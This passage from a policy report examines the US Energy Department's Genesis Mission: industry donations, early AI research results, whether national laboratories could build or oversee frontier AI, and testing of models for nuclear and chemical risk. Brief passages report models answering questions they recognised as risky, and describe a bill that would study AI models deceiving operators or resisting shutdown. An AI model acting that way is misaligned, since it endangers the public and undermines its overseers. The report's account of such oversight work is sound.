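The members' roles overlap. IBM belongs to the consortium, has promised up to $50 million in quantum computer access over five years, and will lead one of the DOE projects, according to GovCon Wire. Doing all three is not improper, but DOE should keep its review of proposals well separated from discussions about donations.

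Companies and other members had committed more than $800 million by July, and Gil's total for industry had reached $2.5 billion by November. In its July announcement, the Department of Energy (2026) did not break down the $800 million by company, type or year, or describe any penalty for a member that gives less than it promised.

Donated services are also hard to value. A company might count a million dollars of cloud credits at full retail price, although supplying them costs less and some researchers may never use them. The credits can still be very useful, but a lab cannot use $2.5 billion in services to pay a graduate student or repair an X-ray source.

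### Company models inside the laboratories

The companies' models are probably their most useful contribution in the short run. DOE promised that the teams it selected in July would get access to its industry partners' models, along with software for building agents and time on supercomputers. Laboratory staff were already using such models before those teams started. In 2025, Los Alamos installed an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. The ModCon teams have used Anthropic's Claude Code to run supercomputer jobs.

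Google has promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens. If DOE divided that equally among the 297 projects, each would get about $135,000 worth. That could last a long time for a team that uses a model to write analysis programs, but an agent that runs continuously could use it up much faster.

A donation also helps a company win customers. A team that has built its software around one company's model may want to pay for the same model when the free tokens run out. The platform's Model Access Gateway should make switching easier. DOE could help further by asking teams to test their software on at least two models before the free period ends.

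### Results after one year

Most of the 297 projects are too new to have results. Gil wrote in October that the Phase II teams "have already demonstrated what is possible", but the same announcement mainly describes what the teams will build. The clearest finished examples come from laboratory projects that began earlier.

| Project | Task and method | Baseline | Reported gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
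| Plant experiment at Oak Ridge | Measure 360 plants from camera images with an AI model on Frontier | Earlier method, about 12 hours of a scientist's time | Analysis about 600 times as fast, with about 100 times as many measurements | A detailed paper by the team |
| Aires Tide test vehicle | Design a vehicle with AI and make it by 3D printing | Traditional manufacturing | 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce | NNSA's own announcement |
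| Moving the MATEY program | An AI agent adapts a program from AMD to Nvidia chips | No human time for comparison | Finished in 55 minutes after fixing six errors | A workshop demonstration |

The plant experiment has the best evidence, because the team described each step and what it replaced. A 600-fold gain cuts 12 hours to a little over a minute. The most useful result, the early warning about dry plants, is harder to express as a multiple. The experiment is a single case, and nobody ran a second greenhouse without the agent to see how many dry plants a technician would have noticed in time.

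The figures for Aires Tide's cost and speed come only from NNSA's announcement, and they combine the effects of AI and 3D printing. Much of the saving could have come from the printing. To separate the two effects, NNSA would need to compare Aires Tide with a vehicle designed without AI and printed on the same machines.

The MATEY test also succeeded, but it has not yet shown a measured gain. Measuring one would require timing experienced programmers on the same job, then repeating the comparison on larger programs. Fifty-five minutes is an enormous improvement if the job takes a programmer a week, but a specialist who knows both kinds of chip might need only an afternoon.

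### Could anyone tell whether research productivity had doubled?

In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026), Gil restated the goal of doubling research productivity within ten years, which would require growth of about 7.2 percent a year. The White House has also described the aim as doubling research output, which is a different and easier goal. Productivity is output divided by the resources used, so a country that doubled both its spending and its discoveries would double its output without becoming more productive.

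The large speedups in the first results are a poor guide to productivity, because they apply to only one part of a scientist's work. If a fraction *f* of a project's time goes to a task that AI makes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the plant study had taken 200 hours of scientists' time, an invented figure, and that 12 of them went to analyzing images. Then *f* is 0.06 and *s* is 600, so *S* is about 1.06, which means the project would be 6 percent faster. Even instant analysis could not double a project's speed unless analysis had taken up at least half of the time. The automated laboratories matter so much to the Genesis Mission because, in many fields, growing samples and running experiments take longer than thinking about them.

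Speed is also only one part of productivity. Paper and patent counts are easy to collect, but researchers can use AI to write many more papers without learning much more. Better measures would be the number of results that other teams have confirmed, or the value of findings as judged by experts who don't know which ones involved AI. Some of DOE's challenges, such as the one on grid decisions, already have usable targets, but DOE would need to state a starting value for each. Even then, meeting a target for one task would be weak evidence about the productivity of American research as a whole.

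DOE also has to count all the resources that go into a result, including donated computing and models. If it counts only its own grants, the mission will look more productive than it is. The distortion could be large, because the $2.5 billion from industry is several times what DOE has announced in awards.

The 2026 call offers a good opportunity for a test. Reviewers compared thousands of proposals, and some must have fallen just short of selection. DOE could follow those teams and the ones that barely succeeded for several years, since the two groups were probably similar at the start. But the winners get money as well as AI, so to separate the two effects, DOE would also need to give some of the unsuccessful teams access to the platform without a grant. Choosing those teams by lottery would make the comparison much stronger.

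On October 8, 2026, DOE announced an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works and which ways of funding it succeed. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) has one sentence linking the initiative to the goal of doubling productivity, and that sentence gives no measure, baseline or budget. The initiative follows a July White House memo directing science agencies to study which of their programs have the greatest impact. DOE is also starting a "Golden Ticket" pilot, which gives reviewers more freedom to support risky ideas. The pilot could be a useful experiment if DOE compares the projects it funds with those chosen by the usual process.

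According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, the AI and quantum office is responsible for tracking the mission's performance. Both chambers of Congress rejected a separate budget for that office. Measuring productivity would cost very little compared with a supercomputer, and DOE has good reason to start soon, because scientists are adopting AI with or without Genesis. Once most of them use it, it will be much harder to establish how productive they were before.

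## Whether laboratory experience equips government to build frontier AI clusters

The Genesis Mission relies on companies for its general-purpose models, and those companies have far larger computers than DOE. If the government wanted to own a frontier cluster instead of leasing out land for one, it would turn to the laboratories, which have run some of the world's largest supercomputers for decades. That experience would help a great deal with operating the cluster, less with training a frontier model, and hardly at all with paying for the chips.

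### How far ahead the companies are

The most detailed comparison of public and private AI computing is still *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. The researchers found them by searching company announcements, TOP500 entries and records of notable AI models. They included a machine if it had AI chips and, when it began operating, at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance. They classed each owner as private, public or mixed.

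By this count, companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. A government machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge, was still the leading system in the data in June 2023. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had about 14 times Frontier's speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

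The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million for Frontier, so xAI paid about 12 times as much for 14 times the speed. Colossus also had newer chips. This suggests that xAI got ahead mainly by spending more, not by knowing more than Oak Ridge about large computers.

Epoch AI's later figures show the private lead growing. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This measure differs from the public and private shares because the other 29 percent includes many smaller companies as well as governments and universities. The public share can therefore hardly exceed 29 percent and is probably much lower.

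Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of public clusters has grown by a factor of 1.8 a year, and that of private clusters by a factor of 2.7. At those rates, the ratio of private to public computing power grows by half every year. The record for a single site is rising even faster, having doubled every seven months since August 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, compared with every nine months in the 2025 study.

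### DOE's machines compared with Portsmouth

The total from Idaho National Laboratory is more than 4 zettaflops at about 230 megawatts. As a rough comparison, the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts at Portsmouth would have about 18 times that power, and the full 8 IT-gigawatts about 35 times.

The laboratory does not list the machines it counted, but its total of 4 zettaflops must include Solstice. Each of Aurora's 63,744 graphics processors has a 16-bit peak of 458 teraflops, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model for that machine. That gives Aurora a peak of 0.029 zettaflops, and a similar calculation for Frontier gives about 0.015. Together they supply only about 1 percent of the total, and El Capitan and Lux fall far short of supplying the rest.

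With Vera Rubin chips, Solstice alone would have a peak of 5 zettaflops, while the original designs of Solstice and Equinox would reach 2.2 together. The power figure fits the original designs better, since Solstice's 200 megawatts plus rough estimates of 20 for Equinox and 8 for Lux add up to 228. The laboratory may therefore have combined the newer design's speed with the older design's power, and left the existing machines out of the power total.

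It is also unclear whether the 230 megawatts includes cooling. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

| What counts as DOE's computing | IT power | First 4.25 IT-gigawatts at Portsmouth | Full 8 IT-gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho's total, if it is all IT power | 230 MW | 18 times as much | 35 times as much |
| Idaho's total, if it includes 20 percent for cooling and other overhead | 192 MW | 22 times | 42 times |
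| El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Lux, all now running | About 101 MW | 42 times | 79 times |

The first row is the fairest comparison of plans, since Portsmouth does not exist yet either. Portsmouth's first 800 megawatts alone, due in 2028, would be more than three times the Idaho total.

### What the laboratories have trained

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) tested whether Frontier could train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The largest needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training, and each of Frontier's processors has 64 gigabytes, so one copy of the model must be spread over at least 219 of them.

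The Oak Ridge team combined three ways of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of the model among several processors. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors, which pass small batches of data from one to the next. Data parallelism runs several copies of this whole setup, each on different training data.

Each method has a drawback. In a simple pipeline, for example, the later processors sit idle until the first batch reaches them. With *p* stages and *m* small batches, the idle time is about (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time, or about 11 percent for eight stages and 64 batches. Much of the team's work was finding a combination of methods that kept these losses low.

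The trillion-parameter model ran at 32 percent of the processors' theoretical peak, and the smaller ones at 36 and 38 percent. Efficiency did not fall when the team increased the number of processors and the amount of work together, up to 3,072 processors, but it fell to 87 percent when the amount of work stayed fixed.

These were speed tests, and the team did not train the models to completion. By a common rule of thumb, a full training run takes six operations per parameter per training token, so a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would require 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At the measured efficiency, the 3,072 processors would need about 20 years. All of Frontier would need about 288 days, if it stayed equally efficient at 25 times the size and nothing broke.

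Argonne also began with plans for a trillion-parameter model, called AuroraGPT. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described those plans and early tests on 64 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* later gave a range of 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. Argonne paid for the work from its internal research funds, according to Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025). A separate technical presentation, also titled *AuroraGPT*, describes much smaller completed runs, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

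A team entirely from the chipmaker Intel carried out the best-documented language-model training on a laboratory machine in 2026. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used Aurora to train a family of models called Mula. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. The largest Mula has 220 billion parameters and uses 10 billion per token.

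The table applies the rule of thumb to each run, counting only the active parameters.

| Run | Parameters | Part of the machine | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge speed tests, 2023 | 1 trillion | Up to 3,072 processors, 4 percent of Frontier | Not trained to completion | Not calculated |
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 64 nodes, 0.6 percent of Aurora | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
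| AuroraGPT-2B | 2 billion | 256 and 520 nodes, 2 and 5 percent | 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Mula-7B-A1B | 6.9 billion, 1.3 billion active | 256 nodes, 2 percent | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Mula-220B-A10B | 220 billion, 10 billion active | 256 nodes, with speed tests on up to 1,024 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 |

The largest Mula model had the least training of the four Aurora models, despite its high parameter count. The two AuroraGPT runs used the most computation, and a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1,400 times as much as either. The smaller Mula model answered 47 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 percent. A similar open model with more training scored 50.5 percent, so Intel's software evidently works, but neither model is near the frontier.

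Laboratory users have also run training jobs on most of Aurora at once. *GURU* (2026) describes one that used 8,000 nodes, about three-quarters of the machine. But that job trained 16 separate models of orbiting objects in parallel, each on about 500 nodes, which is much easier than training one model across all 8,000.

DOE's most ambitious language model will come from outside this line of work. On July 22, 2026, the department and the company Arcee announced Genesis-Science-1, an openly downloadable model for science in the trillion-parameter class. According to Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee has secured the computing and does the training, while DOE's scientists choose problems, supply data and test the results. The Department of Energy (2026) calls the model the first in a series of open models and has invited other organizations to contribute.

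This division of labor is probably sensible, because Arcee had already scaled up to a 400-billion-parameter model over six months, while the largest completed AuroraGPT run in the table is for a 7-billion-parameter model. But it means DOE's own staff will not get the experience of training a trillion-parameter model from start to finish.

### Power, cooling and networks

Laboratory staff know how to cool dense racks of processors and supply them with steady power. Much of this knowledge transfers to an AI cluster, but they have applied it only on a much smaller scale than Portsmouth's.

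The larger problem at Portsmouth is obtaining power, which involves ordering gas turbines, building long transmission lines and getting state approvals. Laboratories that buy electricity from an existing utility have little practice at this. The government could hire a developer to do it, as OpenAI in effect has.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory is trying to apply its knowledge to the industry's problems through the Next-Generation Data Centers Institute. The institute covers cooling, power equipment, grid connections, operations, security, and models of how data centers affect the wider economy. Oak Ridge can give it a campus microgrid and detailed computer models of the laboratory's own facilities for testing ideas. The institute's director, Tom King, has spent a long career on electric grid research, according to the laboratory's *King named director of ORNL’s Next-Generation Data Centers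 Institute*.

That choice of director fits the institute's most useful role, which is advising grid operators and states on gigawatt campuses. They need advice from someone who isn't selling the campuses, and one of the institute's tools already forecasts the cost of the upgrades that utilities would need. The institute has less to teach developers about cooling. Oak Ridge says that cooling can take 40 to 60 percent of a data center's energy, but Portsmouth's plan leaves only 20 percent of its power for everything other than computing, including cooling.

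The laboratories' experience with networks is a better match, because simulations and AI training both need thousands of processors to exchange results constantly. The laboratories have bought some of the fastest networks available. Each Aurora node can send 1.6 terabits per second and each Frontier node 0.8, according to *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026), a paper on a chemistry simulation. In Vooturi and colleagues' speed tests, 32 times as many processors did the work about 29 times as fast.

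That test used about a tenth of Aurora. *GURU* reports that its training job scaled almost perfectly up to 1,600 nodes but lost efficiency at 8,000, which is most of the machine, even though its 16 models were largely independent. A frontier company may also have to connect several buildings or distant sites, and some have reportedly trained models that way already. The laboratories' federated-learning experiments also link distant machines, but those machines exchange results only occasionally, which demands much less of the network.

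### Keeping a long run going

The laboratories and their vendors have useful methods for dealing with broken hardware. Vooturi and colleagues start each run with spare nodes. If a node fails outright, their software swaps in a spare and restarts the run automatically. Some faulty nodes keep running but produce meaningless numbers that would soon spread through the whole model, so the software checks every processor for such numbers.

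The software also saves the full training state to two files in turn, so if one save fails, the other file is still good. It separately saves just the model's parameters, which take an eighth of the space. This lets the team go back further if the training itself goes wrong, for example because of corrupted data.

Whether this would be enough for a much larger cluster is doubtful. If failures are independent, the average time between them is the average lifetime of one chip divided by the number of chips. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each chip fails once in five years:

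- 3,072 chips: a failure every 14 hours
- 100,000 chips: every 26 minutes
- 1.5 million chips: every two minutes or less

A ten-minute restart after each failure is a minor problem on the smallest of these clusters, but on 100,000 chips it would waste more than a quarter of the time, not counting the work lost since the last save. A frontier cluster therefore has to keep running when some of its chips fail, and Solstice would have to as well.

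The laboratories may learn from the companies in this area. OpenAI says it and Nvidia plan to publish a technical paper on what they learn at Portsmouth about testing components and keeping systems running longer between interruptions. Oak Ridge and Argonne could use most of those lessons regardless of who owns the machines.

Scheduling experience is harder to transfer, because the laboratories have become very good at sharing a machine among many teams, a skill that a frontier developer needs less. An international group that includes several DOE laboratories said in a release that training a leading trillion-parameter model takes "months of dedicated time" even on the largest machines (Business Wire, 2023). No laboratory has published a language-model run that took a whole machine for months.

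The difficulty is more about policy than skill, because DOE would have to displace most of a machine's current users. A new cluster that served only a few training projects would avoid this problem.

### Training software and data

When Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge started in 2023, the leading software for large-scale training ran mainly on Nvidia's chips. The team converted it for Frontier's AMD processors and worked around the parts that would not run. Intel's team wrote its own training library for Aurora and made training up to 1.7 times as fast by reorganizing how the processors handle the model's experts.

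This expertise is real, but much of it solves a problem that most frontier companies avoid by buying chips that already have the software. Solstice and Equinox will also use Nvidia chips. The expertise would matter most if the government wanted a cluster that did not depend on Nvidia, or if Nvidia could not deliver enough chips. Intel's employees also did the work on Mula, so a laboratory might have to hire the vendor's experts to repeat it.

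The laboratories may have the most to offer in data preparation. Argonne planned to use around 100 million scientific papers for AuroraGPT. Thakur describes software that estimates how complicated each PDF is, then picks the program that needs the least computing power to read it accurately. Another program finds duplicates, which would otherwise waste training time and make the model more likely to memorize them.

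Scientific measurements are harder to train on because a language model learns from text. Argonne has another language model turn each database record into a short written account. The team had to tell that model to use every field because it tended to skip some. The right description also depends on its purpose, since a virologist and a geneticist would describe the same record differently. A company can hire programmers to do the conversion, but it would still need the laboratories' scientists to judge whether the results make sense.

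AuroraGPT also relied heavily on public collections of web text, books and code, which companies have too. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to follow instructions and reason well. Argonne has worked on this stage with a 7-billion-parameter Llama, but Thakur notes that the team needed more conversations with scientists to learn from. A company with millions of users can collect conversations much more easily.

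### Serving users

Argonne runs a service, much like those companies sell, that lets its researchers send questions to about 30 language models through a web page or from their own programs, without waiting in the supercomputer's queue. By September 2025 the service had answered more than 8.7 million requests and produced over 10 billion tokens.

Ten billion tokens is a lot for one laboratory, but a single node of the machine behind the service can produce about 3,500 tokens per second, so it could have generated them all in about 33 days. At the time, only Argonne staff and users of its computing facility had access to the service.

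An operator serving millions of people needs extra chips, but it also has to keep the service running during maintenance, handle sudden surges in demand, detect misuse and answer complaints at any hour. The laboratories have some of these skills on a small scale, and companies have learned the rest from years of serving paying customers.

The government would need them only if it wanted to offer a public service. For classified work or a few large scientific projects, Argonne's service is probably a good enough template. In any case, the agents in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* run on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry".

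### Money, purchasing and people

The cost of the chips is a bigger obstacle than a lack of any of these skills. Nvidia expects about $100,000 to $133,000 in revenue for each chip in the first part of Portsmouth. At that price, one IT-gigawatt would require $35 billion to $47 billion of chips, or four to six times the Office of Science's annual budget. The $1.2 billion that the president requested for seven AI machines would buy only 9,000 to 12,000 chips. Solstice alone is supposed to have 100,000, so DOE must have been counting on its partners to pay for most of it.

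Private companies are investing far more than DOE. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Companies can also borrow against future revenue, while DOE needs funding from Congress, which refused the $1.2 billion.

The uncertainty also affects research teams. Lockwood notes that the smaller Genesis awards last only six to nine months, and that applicants essentially had to bring an industry partner with a legally binding commitment. These terms are poorly suited to building a permanent team for large training runs, though they may be fine for testing many small ideas.

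The usual purchasing process also takes too long. Summit took four years. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in that time, so a government cluster that matched the record when DOE ordered it would have less than 1 percent of the record when it opened. The actual gap would be smaller, because the record cannot keep rising that fast for many years and a laboratory can order chips that do not exist yet. Buying existing chips helps much more. Lux took about 13 months, during which the record would have grown about 3.6-fold at that rate.

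The rules on contractors are less of an obstacle than they seem. Laboratory operators already have more freedom over pay and hiring than federal agencies do, and DOE could create a new contractor for a new cluster. Oak Ridge already sells computing time on Lux, so the limits on competing with private firms do not prevent a laboratory from doing this.

Pay is still a problem. A laboratory can raise salaries, but it cannot offer shares that might multiply in value. Because DOE reimburses its payroll with public money, it would also be hard to defend paying one engineer many times what the energy secretary earns. Some people will accept less to work on science or national security, as many laboratory staff do now. But few people have experience training frontier models, and their employers have good reason to keep them.

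DOE is also trying to train more people itself. In October 2026 it announced a graduate fellowship that combines AI with another scientific field and places students at laboratories and companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). The fellowship could help the laboratories in several years, though the placements also give companies a good way to recruit the students. It won't provide the experienced team that a frontier cluster would need on its first day.

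### Could the government do it anyway?

The best argument that the government could build a frontier AI cluster is that it wouldn't have to do so alone. DOE could hire the same kinds of firms that OpenAI is relying on at Portsmouth, and its laboratories would be unusually good customers because they know how to specify a large machine and test it before paying. DOE's Frontier supercomputer was the leading AI machine in Epoch AI's data as recently as 2023. On this view, the government has fallen behind because it stopped spending enough to keep up, and it could catch up by spending more.

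Skeptics can reply that money is the whole problem. Congress did not fund FASST and has rejected a much smaller request for Genesis machines. A company can commit billions after a few board meetings and try another investor if one refuses, but DOE can get the money only from Congress. Hiring the same builders would not give DOE a frontier model either, since it would still have to assemble a team to train one.

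The supporters' answer on staffing is fairly strong. Arcee went through increasingly large training runs in six months, so a well-funded group can evidently learn quickly. DOE could also pay such a company to train a model on a government machine alongside laboratory staff. The staff would learn much more than under the present arrangement for Genesis-Science-1, in which Arcee provides both the computing and the training.

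A harder objection, which Taufer and colleagues raised about FASST, is that chips from a one-time purchase soon become obsolete. Congress would have to pay for each new generation. Companies hope to cover that cost with revenue from customers, but DOE has no comparable income, so a single large appropriation would probably give it a leading machine for only a year or two.

Supporters could answer that the government doesn't need to match OpenAI to train models on weapons data or run sensitive experiments that should not take place on a company's computers. A secure cluster of a few hundred megawatts would be roughly the size of Solstice, and the laboratories could probably operate it well.

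The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes making Frontier, Aurora and other laboratory supercomputers "exclusive American AI training grounds", with preferential access for US companies. This would do little for the leading developers, who already have much larger clusters. It could help smaller companies, but they would take computing time from the scientists for whom DOE bought the machines. Selling part of a new machine, as Oak Ridge does with Lux, seems a better way to help smaller companies.

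Before asking Congress for a much larger cluster, DOE could test its staff on Solstice, which it already plans to have. It could reserve most of the machine for a few months and have a laboratory team train one large model to completion, with outside help where necessary. The run would show how often the machine fails, how much of its theoretical speed the team can use, and which skills the team lacks. DOE would also learn whether its scientists want the resulting model enough to give up the computing time.

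## Whether laboratory experience equips government to oversee frontier AI

Overseeing frontier AI takes far fewer chips than building it, so DOE's lack of money for hardware matters less here. Oversight involves three jobs. Testing models for dangerous abilities requires access to the model and people who understand those dangers. Securing the sites where companies train models requires control over who and what can access the weights. Checking how much computing a developer uses, and for what, requires records that usually only the operator has. The laboratories are unusually good at testing for nuclear risk and have some relevant experience with the other two jobs, but DOE can do very little of this work unless the developer agrees.

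### Testing models for nuclear risk

NNSA's best-documented work on frontier models is with Anthropic. A company has trouble testing for nuclear risk alone because it may not know which facts are secret. Anthropic began working with NNSA in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year doing adversarial tests on Claude in a secure environment. The two then built a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or concerning:

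1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish weapons questions from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. This way, NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations.
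4. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the program, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were about weapons. If the test had exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were about weapons, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 were harmless. Making no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent.

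Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because very few real users are trying to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose there are 100 dangerous conversations and 1 million harmless ones about nuclear subjects. A classifier that caught 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99 percent of its warnings would be wrong.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The 96 percent figure applies only to the artificial test, and Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations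 when it announced the classifier in August 2025.

Anthropic offered the method to other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But a classifier protects a model only while the developer controls access to the model, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifier.

NNSA has been slower to build its own testing equipment. In October 2024, President Biden gave it 120 days to develop a way to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks. More than a year later, limited infrastructure still prevented rapid tests, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, is providing $28.4 million for an NNSA project that began in December 2025. The money must also cover wildfire mapping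 and software for assessing radiation emergencies.

DOE also tests some AI for the electricity industry. In April 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the Mjölnir testbed at Livermore, which evaluates models for planning and running the grid. The testbed helps utilities choose and secure their software, but it does not oversee the companies that train frontier models.

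### Joint testing with the Commerce Department

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divides the testing of AI models between DOE and the Commerce Department. DOE leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats and does some chemical and biological testing. Commerce leads other unclassified tests, including those for cyberattacks and for models that escape human control. DOE also promised to try to give Commerce time on its supercomputers and, for staff with the right clearances, on classified cloud systems.

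Commerce negotiates with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. DOE's part in joint testing therefore depends on access that Commerce arranges and companies can refuse. The departments' agreement runs until August 2029, but it is not legally binding and provides no money, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

The Commerce office that does this work began as the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, the office signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps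 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the center versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where NNSA has the most to contribute.

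DOE belongs to the center's joint testing group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The group had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It is unclear how many of the 40 evaluations DOE worked on.

The center can also build tests without DOE in the lead. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the center. Its 600 questions cover knowledge that could help someone make either useful or harmful substances. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models often recognized that a question was risky and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

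The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the main decision on cyber risk. The NSA's director determines which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to need special treatment. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it does not name DOE. The White House finalized the details in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

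### The bill that would make DOE testing mandatory

All of this testing relies on companies' cooperation. On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require testing and put DOE in charge of it.

The bill covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would just exceed that threshold, while Argonne's AuroraGPT runs fell far short. Genesis-Science-1, the open model that the company Arcee is training with DOE, might exceed it. If it does, DOE would have to evaluate a model that its own scientists helped develop.

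Developers would have to take part in the program and, if DOE asked, hand over their code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. They could not release a covered model without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million per day of violation, or $365 million for a full year. That minimum is about 1 percent of the cost of chips for one IT-gigawatt, so the ban on release would be a much stronger deterrent.

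The bill would give DOE 90 days to set up the program. The program would offer classified tests, including attempts by experts to get around a model's safeguards, and give each developer a report on the results. It would also study whether models deceive their operators, resist being shut down or could help a foreign adversary. The bill also covers harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, which the laboratories are poorly placed to test for.

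Within 360 days, DOE would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill gives DOE no power to block a model that does badly in the tests, so a developer that takes part and provides what DOE requests may release the model whatever the results. The release ban also applies only when people outside the company get access, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model internally.

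Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding. That seems the more immediate problem, because NNSA already lacks the equipment for rapid nuclear tests and the bill would have DOE test for many other risks.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. A year later, the sponsors were still pressing for a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Unless Congress passes the bill, it will expire in January 2027, as the Senate's FASST bill did two years earlier.

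A House bill from July 2026 suits the laboratories better because it covers only nuclear risk. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA to set up a testing program. The program would use the national laboratories, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026).

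The testers would check, for example, whether models reveal secret nuclear data or help someone acquire nuclear material illegally. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the law could cover a developer that invests $2 billion in AI over five years or uses a very large amount of computing for training. NNSA already has staff with the knowledge and clearances for this work but would still need better equipment.

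### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive or takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Former weapons sites have plenty of experience with fences and armed guards, but these do little to stop an employee or hacker from sending such a file.

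The laboratories also have more relevant experience. They run classified computers on isolated networks, vet the people who use them and record what users do. Los Alamos has an OpenAI model on Venado. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic and NNSA have been working on ways to use Claude safely in top-secret environments. So the weapons laboratories have experience protecting companies' models, at least on government machines.

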